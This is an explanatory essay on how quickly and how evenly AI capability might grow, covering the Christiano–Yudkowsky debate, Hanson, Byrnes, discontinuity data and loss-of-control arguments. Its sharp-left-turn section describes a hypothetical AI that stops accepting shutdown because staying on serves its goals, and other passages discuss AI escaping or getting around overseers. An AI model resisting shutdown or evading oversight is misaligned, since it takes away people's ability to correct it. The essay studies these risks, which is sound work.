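# Gradual or sudden AI takeoff, and the argument that uneven capability growth leads to loss of control

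## What takeoff means, and how speed, continuity and evenness differ

In writing on artificial intelligence, *takeoff* means the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Some people doubt this will happen, and those who expect it disagree about how. Each system might be only a little better than the one before, so that people encounter each new ability in a weak form first. Or a laboratory might finish training a system that is far more capable than any before it. The older debate mostly passed over whether AI would improve at everything at about the same pace, or be brilliant at some tasks for years while still poor at others.

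The answers affect how far people could learn by trial and error. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of "jailbreaks", tricks that make a chatbot ignore its rules. When someone finds one, the developer can fix the flaw in the next version. Developers could keep doing this in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one a system might become too powerful to modify safely before the fix was ready, so they would have to find the flaws beforehand.

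### Four properties

Speed is how much calendar time a takeoff takes. According to Kokotajlo's note for the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days.

A takeoff is continuous if progress stays close to what the past trend would predict, without sudden jumps, even if it is very fast. A quantity that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year, and no month of that year departs from the trend. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to Mount Everest, where every point on the face is close in height to the point a millimetre away, but skiing down would still be dangerous. The essay discusses a forecast that Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released in January 2023.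 He expected about three years to pass between AI that could in principle do 20 percent of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. His central scenario contains no jumps. Progress could also be slow overall but discontinuous, if a field stagnated for decades, gained twenty years' worth of progress at once, and then became very slow again.

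Concentration describes whether one project has far more capable systems than the rest of the world or many projects are roughly level. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of an effort to map the arguments about AI risk as a diagram of linked questions, gives two reasons to treat concentration separately from speed and continuity. If most of the cost of building advanced AI is a fixed cost that few can pay, there may be only a few leaders even when progress is smooth. And if everyone's research speeds up together, progress can be extremely fast without anyone pulling ahead. The three are still related, since a large jump in capability would probably leave one project alone in front for a while.

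Progress is even when different abilities reach a given level at about the same time. Suppose a self-driving car improves a little every month at everything it does. It may still notice cyclists better than any human driver years before it can cope with roadworks in the rain. Its progress is continuous, because each ability improves smoothly, but very uneven. In AI, this unevenness is usually called *jaggedness*.

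AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses the same car to show how unevenness might itself produce a jump. If nobody lets the car on the road until its weakest skill is good enough, its strongest skill will by then be far above human level, and the safety of cyclists could improve abruptly when such cars become common. AI Impacts doubts that this happens often, since people rarely have to replace a human worker all at once. They can use the strong skill early, with a person covering for the weak ones.

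### Two ways to measure a jump

AI Impacts offers a way to measure whether a jump is large. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict, and it measures the size in years of earlier progress needed to produce the same gain. If a score has been rising by two points a year and a new system adds twenty at once, the discontinuity is ten years. AI Impacts counts one discontinuity in the record of computer chess ratings, a jump of a little over five years in 2007. It judged jumps of more than about ten years to be rare across technologies, though at the time it had verified only about five of them and had not finished looking.

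The definition is somewhat flexible. AI Impacts leaves out the first step from zero, because the first scooter of a new brand would otherwise count as infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand. It also says it uses judgment when it extends the old trend, which can affect whether a change counts as a jump. If a measure has gone 1, 2, 4, 8 and now reads 16, someone who expected the last step to repeat would have predicted 12 and would see a jump, while someone who expected another doubling would not.

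The other working definition is economic. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, called a takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles (and likewise an eight-year doubling before a two-year one). *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or just under 3 percent growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent growth a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. In a slow takeoff, the world would therefore spend some years growing much faster than it does today before output first doubled in a single year.

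Kokotajlo applied the test to estimates of past world output, looking for times when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, and it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. Something similar probably happened in the six millennia before that, around the beginnings of farming, though records for that period are thin. But the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by this standard, and a fast one would have no precedent in the last five thousand years.

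Output is an indirect measure, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known proponent of the sudden view, makes this objection in the 2021 transcript of his conversation with Christiano. He expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. Abilities that a company keeps in-house, or that regulators keep off public roads, barely affect output, so economic growth could look steady while AI systems were changing quickly. He readily said that the world would fail Christiano's test, but he did not think it measured the right thing.

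The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" over Christiano's word "slow", because newcomers hear "slow" and conclude that advanced AI is a long way off. On the gradual picture, modest AI helps a little with AI research and better AI helps more, so the late stages may arrive sooner than they would if nothing happened until a single breakthrough. Yudkowsky objected that this comparison holds only if the date of the breakthrough is fixed in advance, and said he would draw the gradual curve as starting earlier and reaching the top later. The terms "gradual" and "sudden" avoid most of this confusion. *Gradualism* is the view that each very capable AI will follow a slightly less capable one with no large jump between them, even if the whole transition is fast. A *sudden takeoff* contains a jump far larger than past trends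 would predict.

### AGI, superintelligence and what one score can hide

Takeoff is the passage from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Davidson defined both in much the same way, and his best guess was that one to twelve months would separate them.

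There are other definitions of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, lists eight. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of most economically valuable work, some surveys ask about doing most professions as well as a typical person, and a stricter standard requires AI to match the best human experts at virtually everything. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to put the machines to work.

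All these definitions treat "human level" as a single point that a system reaches, which is misleading if abilities don't rise together. Sarma and colleagues review a 2025 attempt by Dan Hendrycks and others to score AI systems on ten areas of human cognition, such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4's overall AGI score was 27 percent and GPT-5's was 57 percent. Both models' abilities were highly uneven, with critical gaps in areas including long-term memory.

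An average score can hide large differences between abilities. For example, two hypothetical systems scored from 0 to 100 on ten abilities could both average 57, one by scoring 57 on every ability and the other by scoring 95 on six and 0 on the other four. An employer looking for an all-round assistant would want the first system. Someone worried about computer break-ins would need to know whether hacking was among the second system's six strong abilities, which the average doesn't show.

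Models of takeoff often assume *even progress*, meaning that a single number or level can describe a system's capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), for example, tracks AI capability on an index that stands at 0 when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and at 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. Moving from 0 to 1 at full speed takes 18 months, a figure taken from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A single index makes the mathematics of takeoff tractable, but because such a model assumes that abilities rise together, its results cannot be evidence that they do.

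### Loss of control

Much of the concern about takeoff is about *loss of control*, a state in which people can no longer stop or correct AI systems that act against their wishes. If a system makes a damaging mistake and its operators then switch it off, they have not lost control.

It is easy to assume that this requires a sudden takeoff. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows with a little algebra that it doesn't. Write C_AI for the capability of AI systems and C_control for people's capacity to control them, both on the same scale, and let the gap between them be

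G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

If C_AI grows faster than C_control over some period, G grows too, even if both curves are smooth. The paper notes that a widening gap may still be small and may never reach the point at which safeguards fail. If control starts 20 units ahead, and AI gains 6 units a year against control's 4, control stays ahead for ten years. Control problems also don't require acceleration, since a system can be badly controlled even when its abilities aren't growing.

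The formula has the same weakness as the average score, because it gives an AI system a single number. A system could be far behind on C_AI but well ahead in the two or three abilities that matter for getting around its overseers. One of the main disagreements about uneven growth is whether this is a realistic worry.

### From Good to the present disagreement

The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. Hanson expected a transition like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with many inventors each contributing over decades or longer, while Yudkowsky expected AI to reach superintelligence within hours to a few years. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished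 slow, moderate and fast takeoffs. In February 2018 Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff, using new arguments and the output test, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. On 14 September 2021 he and Yudkowsky discussed their disagreement on a Discord server but did not settle it.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes where these three seem to stand, alongside a sceptic who expects AI to change growth far less. "Intelligence explosion" here means that AI improves AI so effectively that progress keeps accelerating without more human effort.

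| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump around human-level AI, self-improvement aside | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Output doubles every few weeks or months | Output doubles over years or longer |
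| Many comparably powerful systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A takeoff can be called "gradual" and still be fast. Hanson, for example, expects an economy that doubles in weeks, with no jump and no explosion. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect an explosion but disagree about what comes before it.

The table has no row for evenness. That question arose separately, as an objection to picturing intelligence as a single level that rises past the human mark, which both gradualists and their opponents could assume. Critics of that picture call even progress a just-so story, repeated because it is neat. Some of them also argue that AI far ahead in a few abilities could cause loss of control well before anything deserves the name superintelligence. Others conclude that the weak spots in such uneven systems would keep people in charge.

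## The case for a sudden takeoff

People who expect a sudden takeoff give several reasons. The oldest is an analogy with human evolution. Others concern AI systems that lack a single crucial ability, and ways of building AI that nobody has found yet. AI that speeds up AI research could also cause a jump, but Yudkowsky and the writers closest to him think a jump could happen without it.

### A small change in brains

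Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the evolutionary argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

1. Human and chimpanzee brains share a basic design. Ours have somewhat different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the main difference is that they are three or four times larger.
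2. Our ancestors' brains changed in small steps over a few million years, a short time in evolution.
3. The resulting difference in power is enormous. Humans have been to the moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable.
4. So at some point in a series of small changes to the brain, the results grew out of all proportion to the changes.
5. AI systems also improve through changes in size and design, and nobody understands intelligence well enough to rule out a similar point ahead of them.
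6. A modest improvement could therefore produce an AI system far more powerful than the one before it.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this a threshold effect and compare it to nuclear fission. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and each leads to an average of 0.99 new ones, it has died out after a thousand generations. If each leads to 1.01, there are about 21 million neutrons by then. The physics is the same in both cases, and adding a little uranium is enough to move from the first to the second. They aren't reassured by the smooth charts from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, because a quantity can rise smoothly while its effects change abruptly.

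AI models also grow much faster than brains did. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, a thousandfold increase in about four years. At that rate, a model grows by the chimpanzee-to-human factor every seven to nine months. But developers have already made five or six such increases, and although the models improved greatly, no single increase opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that size alone is the key. They write that the next factor of three or four might be enough, or that it might take a new design and a decade of research. Their argument gives a reason to take a jump seriously but almost no guidance about when to expect one.

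### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to produce technology. Richard Ngo quotes and examines this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Evolution doesn't favor skills because they will matter to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains a lot. On this account, chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution never selected them for it, so their example is little evidence of how hard it would be to make a slightly worse version of a human.

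AI Impacts makes a similar point. Evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and it is unclear that humans made an unusually large advance over earlier hominids by that standard. If something had instead selected for human-like success, AI Impacts would expect it to have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like us but somewhat less capable. AI developers select for usefulness throughout development, so they should get the somewhat less capable version first. Similarly, if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would be using huge amounts of it well before their systems reached human level, leaving no large reserve to add at the end.

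Another reply is that humans pulled ahead because the way they improved had changed. Berglund (2020), in *Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI*, attributes the jump to the shift from biological to cultural evolution, in which people pass on what they have learned and their descendants add to it. For the analogy to hold, AI would need a comparable change, such as systems that rewrite their own code or coordinate at high speed. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that AI has already had its version of this change. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, summarises the argument in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He writes that humans transmit ideas at a far higher rate than any other animal, and that language models are already closer to humans in this respect. Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this, writing that AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the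 start, so language and science need not be thresholds for AI as they may have been for humans.

Ngo finds Christiano's reply plausible but far from fully convincing. He asks why chimpanzees have so little culture when culture proved so valuable. He assigns a 45 percent probability to the explanation that fits Christiano's view, that evolution failed to select for culture. But he assigns 40 percent to the possibility that culture isn't very useful until an animal is nearly human in other ways, and 15 percent to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to develop before other skills are in place. In either of the last two cases, an AI system might also gain an important ability quickly once it had the others, even if its developers had been trying hard to make the system useful all along.

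A little arithmetic shows how culture could become valuable abruptly. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and a failure ends the chain. The expected number of people who ever hold the skill, counting its inventor, is

1 / (1 − p).

At 90 percent accuracy that is 10 people, at 95 percent it is 20, and at 99 percent it is 100, so the last few points of accuracy raise the number far more than the earlier ones. But this applies to each skill separately. Catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so a species whose accuracy slowly improves might add skills to its culture one by one, with no jump in the total.

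Ngo also doubts that developers are so much better than evolution at noticing what matters. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers of modern AI systems choose a training task they can measure and hope that the skills they want will follow, rather than designing each skill. This puts them closer to evolution's position than Christiano's reply suggests.

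A late discovery might matter more than an early one, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. For example, an idea might make a small training run twice as efficient and a very large one fifty times as efficient. If researchers find it early, efficiency improves gradually as their training runs grow. If they find it when they already have enormous data centres, they get the factor of fifty at once. There is some evidence that important ideas work like this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed key innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a factor of ten. They estimated that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten. MIT FutureTech's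 summary of the work, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gains to innovations that improve efficiency more at larger scale. This supports Ngo's worry about late discoveries, but the gains in the period studied built up as computing power grew.

Anyone making a general argument that intelligence always improves smoothly has to explain why humans are so far ahead of other animals. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff) objects that the post's case against a jump would also show that humans couldn't have left chimpanzees behind. Christiano's argument survives this objection because he explains both the human case and how AI differs from it. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff after working through these arguments. Human evolution shows that a huge jump in power can follow small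 changes in a brain, but it is weak evidence that this will happen when people are looking for every useful step along the way.

### The "sharp left turn"

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares puts more weight on the human case, calling it the one real example of intelligence being developed. He points out that humans, with their machines, abruptly broke the previous trends in how fast and how high animals could fly and how much cargo they could carry. He expects some team to build an AI system that becomes good at physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats. He calls this moment a "sharp left turn". His main claim is that the system's capability will then carry over to new situations but its *alignment*, meaning how far it pursues what its developers intended, won't.

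He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and to avoid stripping the landscape in Minecraft. It also trains them to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system makes the turn. It keeps the habits that help it see the world accurately, such as not convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. But it stops being willing to be shut down, because almost anything it might want is easier to get if it keeps running.

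On this view, feedback from the world corrects a system's bad reasoning but not its bad aims. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training pushes it towards better ones. But if a system's aims match its developers' wishes in every test and depart from them only elsewhere, the tests reveal no error for training to correct. Soares again uses evolution as his example. Natural selection shaped our ancestors entirely by how well they passed on their genes, and they evolved hunger and sexual desire because these helped them do so. When humans became clever enough to understand what they had been selected for, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

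Pope and Beren Millidge hold the opposite view, that alignment generalises further than capability. People usually know what they want before they know how to get it. Byrnes illustrates their point by saying he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against it. An AI system that learned preferences like this one could apply them to plans no human could have come up with.

Byrnes thinks much depends on how independently the AI works. If people check every step, they can judge each new option as it comes up. But an AI system might spend a long time having ideas, keeping the good ones and building on them, and it would then face choices that nobody considered during training. Instead of Soares's analogy, he prefers one in which a designer called Ev gives humans their drives 100,000 years ago and returns today to find ice cream, birth control and video games. Jacob Cannell and Katja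 Grace have argued that humans have done rather well by evolution's standard, since they still have children and haven't gone extinct. Byrnes answers that the story shows only that Ev would be surprised, not whether she would be pleased, and that AI developers might be surprised too.

He is less sure that the transition will be sharp, and would bet on one more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years. Someone can therefore accept much of what Soares says about alignment without accepting that there will be a sudden jump.

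Soares's claim is also hard to test in advance. He says that a language model's good answers to moral questions are little evidence either way, and he admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He writes that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might AI passing certain levels of capability without a sharp turn, but he doesn't say which levels. In the comments on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a reader argues that each generation of models gives people experience they can use to fix problems before the next. Someone replies that this amounts to saying the turn will never happen because it hasn't happened yet, though they call this reading uncharitable. Both have a point, since years of smooth progress should make an imminent jump seem somewhat less likely but are weak evidence about systems that work differently.

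### One missing piece

A jump might also come from fixing a single weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that human intelligence may have worked only once many different abilities were each good enough. They add that AI might now have most of what it needs but be held back by something that never held humans back, possibly long-term memory or the ability to keep learning.

Take a system with ten components, each at a level from 1 to 10, and suppose that its output is only as good as its weakest component:

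output = min(c₁, c₂, …, c₁₀).

Suppose a system has ten components and its output is limited by the weakest. Nine components are at 10 and memory is at 1, so the output is 1. If a laboratory then raises memory to 10, the output rises from 1 to 10. The average of the ten components rises only from 9.1 to 10, so someone following the average would see an improvement of about a tenth when the system became ten times as capable.

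The unevenness causes the jump. If all ten components had risen together, the output would have passed through 2, 3 and 4 on its way to 10, and people would have seen each level. Instead, progress in nine components did not show in the output until the tenth caught up.

The size of the jump depends on the gap between the weakest component and the next weakest. If the ten components are at levels 1 through 10, repairing the worst one only raises the output to 2, because the next weakest then limits the system. The repair also has to be quick. If memory is the bottleneck and improves by one level a year, so does the output. Developers have good reason to work on an obvious bottleneck, and they may well improve it gradually. The argument therefore applies only to a system with one component that is far weaker than the rest, resists improvement for a long time, and then improves quickly.

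The jump is also smaller if a person covers for the weak skill, as with the self-driving car. If a human assistant supplies memory at level 6, fixing the AI's own memory raises the output only from 6 to 10. This would do little to prevent loss of control, because an AI system acting against people's wishes has no assistant, and what it could do alone would still go from 1 to 10.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't say which piece is missing, and they think there could be a dozen candidates. This makes their argument hard to refute, but also hard to use for predicting a jump. Someone would need to know that the other components were already strong enough, and that fixing the weakness they had found wouldn't reveal another.

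### A method nobody has found yet

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different kind of algorithm, more like the one in the human brain, will. He thinks this algorithm could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in zero to two years. He knows this view is unpopular, and estimates that more than 95 percent of the people working on AI safety and governance treat language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence.

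Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. He describes it as a roughly uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building it fit in our rather small genome. Yet with this one design, humans learned to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models lack it, and that developers are making up for this with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

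The figures he gives are guesses, but they show how far he is from most forecasters:

| | Byrnes's guess | His comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power to train a human-level system | About what one gaming graphics card provides | 1,000 times as much for language models in 2022 |
| Research needed to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years | Millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario |
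| Time until the new method arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years | Sooner, for those who expect language models to get there |

A reasonable objection is that someone should already have found something so valuable and inexpensive. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare. But he gives examples of things people could have invented much earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and notes that nobody has yet proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize. A solution that is simple in hindsight can still take decades to find. AI Impacts considered a general version of this argument and found it weak. People have invented many simple things, and large discontinuities have still been rare, so simplicity alone gives little reason to expect one.

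Byrnes argues that the last stretch would be short by comparing the new method to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, which contains a great deal of knowledge. A system that doesn't imitate has to work everything out for itself, so it would look unimpressive for most of its development. By the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't, it would have solved nearly all the hard problems, and only a little more work would take it past humans. He thinks the first such system might reach superintelligence before anyone had sold it, or even used it much inside the laboratory.

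In the most detailed reply under the essay, a commenter argues that weaker versions would come before the finished one. Researchers would probably combine an early version with language models to get useful results sooner. They would also try it on giant clusters of chips before they knew how to make it run on a single chip. The commenter expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He adds that language models have a simple core too, and that a thirty-page guide could explain much of it, but reaching the present systems still took many years of research. He estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play in Go took 30 to 300 times more computing power. A developer with spare data centres might cover that quickly, but it isn't a trivial amount.

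Byrnes thinks that people who expect smooth progress have to name something that would let the new method do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't see what that would be. One plausible answer is that the brain's algorithm may consist of, say, twenty separate ideas, each hard to discover. Evolution works in small steps, and each step generally has to be useful when it happens, so a partial version of the algorithm should be useful too. AI with five of the twenty ideas might be very expensive to run, or only as capable as an unskilled worker, and people would have time to study it. Byrnes could still be right if one of the ideas provides most of the benefit.

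Past improvements in language models have been much slower than the one Byrnes expects. His *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how long it takes to halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance, ranging from six to eight months. At eight months, a thousandfold saving takes almost seven years. Byrnes expects a saving of that size along with a large gain in ability, so the discontinuity would be even larger by AI Impacts' measure. However, he argues that the past trend comes from language models' dependence on data and computing power, so he doesn't think it is a good guide.

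A new approach recently changed the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers got this acceleration by extending language models, much as the reply to Byrnes would predict, and it gives no sign that language models were reaching a ceiling. But reasoning models are still language models, so they can't show what would happen if someone replaced the underlying method. On the evidence so far, Byrnes's scenario is possible, and its probability depends mostly on a claim about the brain that nobody can yet check.

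### What the conclusion depends on

Yudkowsky and Soares say their main conclusion, that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it, doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff. They think a fast one is fairly likely, but their argument requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us, whether quickly or slowly. Speed matters to them because it affects how soon people have to act, and they write that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and then two days to go the rest of the way.

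But AI that surpasses us would be no threat if it reliably wanted what we want, so their conclusion depends on the claim that developers won't know how to give such a system the aims they intend. Soares treats alignment as a technical problem that people could solve, as they have solved others. He is pessimistic because he thinks almost nobody is working on the hard part, and because people would have to solve it before they had much experience with general intelligence.

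This makes takeoff speed more important than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. A gradual takeoff leaves room for trial and error, which people could use to correct an AI system's aims if the lessons from one system still applied to the next. Soares expects those lessons to fail when they are most needed. If he is right, a slow takeoff mainly gives people more time to be falsely reassured. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* disputes one of the book's central arguments. He thinks people could use AI systems' work safely by gaining enough influence over the systems' motivations and over what they are able to do. He and Soares could agree about how fast AI will improve and still disagree about whether anyone would survive it.

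## The case for gradual progress

Gradualists argue from how people usually develop technology and how often past technologies have made sudden jumps. They mostly don't claim to know how intelligence works.

### The worse version comes first

Christiano's 2018 argument starts from the premise that, for almost anything people might want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to figure out. The worse version may be slower, more expensive, less reliable or less general, and builders can usually choose which faults to accept. If many people want the thing and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build the worse version first.

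Because many people want very powerful AI, Christiano expected someone to build slightly weaker AI first. He thought it would bring almost as much economic growth and military strength, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

Suppose it takes ten years of research to build AI that can do all of an accountant's job, and four years to build AI that can do a third of it. Accounting firms would pay for the partial version, so developers would start selling it in year four and keep improving it. By year ten the profession would have been changing for six years, and the last step would be from AI that does nearly all of the job to AI that does all of it.

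The argument relies heavily on competition. The Astral Codex Ten essay on Christiano and Yudkowsky imagines a company that keeps improving its products but sells almost none of them because it forgot to have a sales department. When the chief executive notices and hires salespeople, sales go from near zero to millions overnight. In Christiano's view, evolution was like this company, but an industry full of rivals looking for profit is unlikely to neglect something so obvious for years.

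Yudkowsky thinks the world neglects obvious things all the time. He points to the failure to prepare for Covid-19 and to years of poor decisions by Japan's central bank. He also borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", meaning important knowledge that people could find but few have. If there is a secret on the way to AGI, the first project to find it might get far ahead of everyone else. Christiano answers that new technology generally takes a lot of work, and larger rewards generally attract more people to do it. The Wright brothers found something others had missed, but few people were working on powered flight, and there wasn't much money in being first.

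Far more people work on AI now than worked on aviation in 1903, which supports Christiano's view. But if Byrnes is right that superintelligence needs a different kind of algorithm, the money that companies spend on language models does little to ensure that anyone finds a weak version of that algorithm early.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI that does AI research, and expects systems that are mediocre at it to come before any that are excellent. Programmers were using GitHub Copilot, which turns plain-English descriptions into code, when no AI system could run a research project by itself. Whether gradually better research tools could still cause a jump depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next, which is a question for growth models.

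Deciding what counts as a slightly worse version is difficult. In 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single model that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. Some people on the forum LessWrong described it as an AGI below human level, and others as thoroughly underwhelming. The median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus moved about ten years earlier, although many people argued that nothing about Gato should have surprised the forecasters. A gradualist can see Gato as an early, weak form of general AI, while someone who expects a jump can say that it lacked whatever makes intelligence general and so is no evidence of how general AI will arrive.

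### Hanson's modules

Hanson doubts a jump for a different reason. He thinks "intelligence" is just a name for average ability across many mental tasks. A brain does these tasks with a large collection of specialised modules that evolution has refined. Most tasks use many modules at once, and he thinks this is enough to explain why some people are better than others at nearly everything, without assuming that clever people have more of a single ingredient.

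Software also consists of modules, which programmers have been accumulating for more than seventy years. Much of their work is adapting an existing module to a slightly different use. Hanson estimates that a system able to perform well across a wide range of tasks would need thousands of good modules. Improving any one of them would not make the system much more intelligent.

Hanson was responding to Bostrom's scenario in which a single project, with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, becomes powerful enough within weeks to take over. Such a project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, and everyone else is already trying to innovate. If better software makes it easier to write better software, this helps the project's rivals too. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it couldn't earn money by selling them. Hanson compares Bostrom's picture to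 that of someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and who might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it in the town square until everybody bowed. Actual industry took thousands of inventions and operates in thousands of places.

The disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is partly about how a system's ability depends on its modules. If a system has 1,000 equally good modules and its ability is their average, doubling the quality of one raises its ability by a tenth of a percent. If its ability depends on its weakest module, fixing that one could improve the whole system enormously. Most tasks need many modules, so real systems are probably somewhere in between. But with thousands of modules, it would be a strange coincidence if exactly one were limiting all the rest.

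Hanson allows one exception. If engineers learned to copy a human brain into a computer, the last improvement might matter a great deal, because a copy that almost works isn't much use. This is consistent with Christiano's argument, which also requires the worse version to be useful.

Hanson's account of how people would build AI has held up poorly. In 2014 he thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities, and he wrote that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen the choice of architecture make a huge difference. Since then, developers have improved translation, programming and exam results together by training large networks to predict text, rather than writing a separate module for each. His conclusion has held up better, because several companies have built comparable language models and none has left the rest of the world behind. This is evidence about how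 concentrated AI progress is, but not much evidence about how fast it will be.

### What happened in other technologies

AI Impacts' study of discontinuities eventually covered 38 technological trends. The researchers collected past records for each trend and measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the previous rate of progress. They called a jump of at least 100 years a large discontinuity, and found ten events that clearly produced one.

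The ten events in 38 trends don't show that about a quarter of technologies jump, because a single trend can contain more than one event and AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to have discontinuities. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid this selection bias by surveying technologies without selecting for jumps, and arrived at a rate of 24 percent. That rate is high enough to count against being confident that progress will be gradual.

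But many of the jumps were in measures that people didn't care much about. During the First World War, Germany built the Paris Gun to shell the city from a great distance. Its shells rose more than 40 kilometres, about six times the previous record for anything people had launched. People don't generally consider the gun a military success. A huge advance is easier to make on a narrow measure than on something many people are already working hard to improve, such as the ability to win a war.

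The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, caused a jump in the crossing speed record for a different reason. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none had enough range to cross the ocean. When one did, it was far faster than any ship. If the Wrights' first aeroplane had been able to fly that far, the record would have improved much more smoothly, because their aeroplane was not much faster than a ship.

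This case should worry gradualists more than the Paris Gun does. Speed and range each improved gradually, and the jump appeared in a measure that depended on both. Similarly, if an AI system needs several abilities to escape human control, each ability could improve gradually, but the system's chance of escaping could still rise quickly from zero to high.

AI has had fewer surprises of this kind. AI Impacts examined AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that people often cite as a sudden breakthrough, and did not classify it as a large discontinuity.

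Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questions whether any of this history is relevant. He argues that the laws of physics don't depend on whether inventions usually have a small impact at first. To estimate the power of the first nuclear bomb, someone in 1940 would have done better to study chain reactions than the first telescope or steam engine. Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are probably the best counterexample to his argument. But he thinks there were special reasons for that jump, including the large gap between chemical and nuclear energy and the minimum amount of material that a chain reaction needs.

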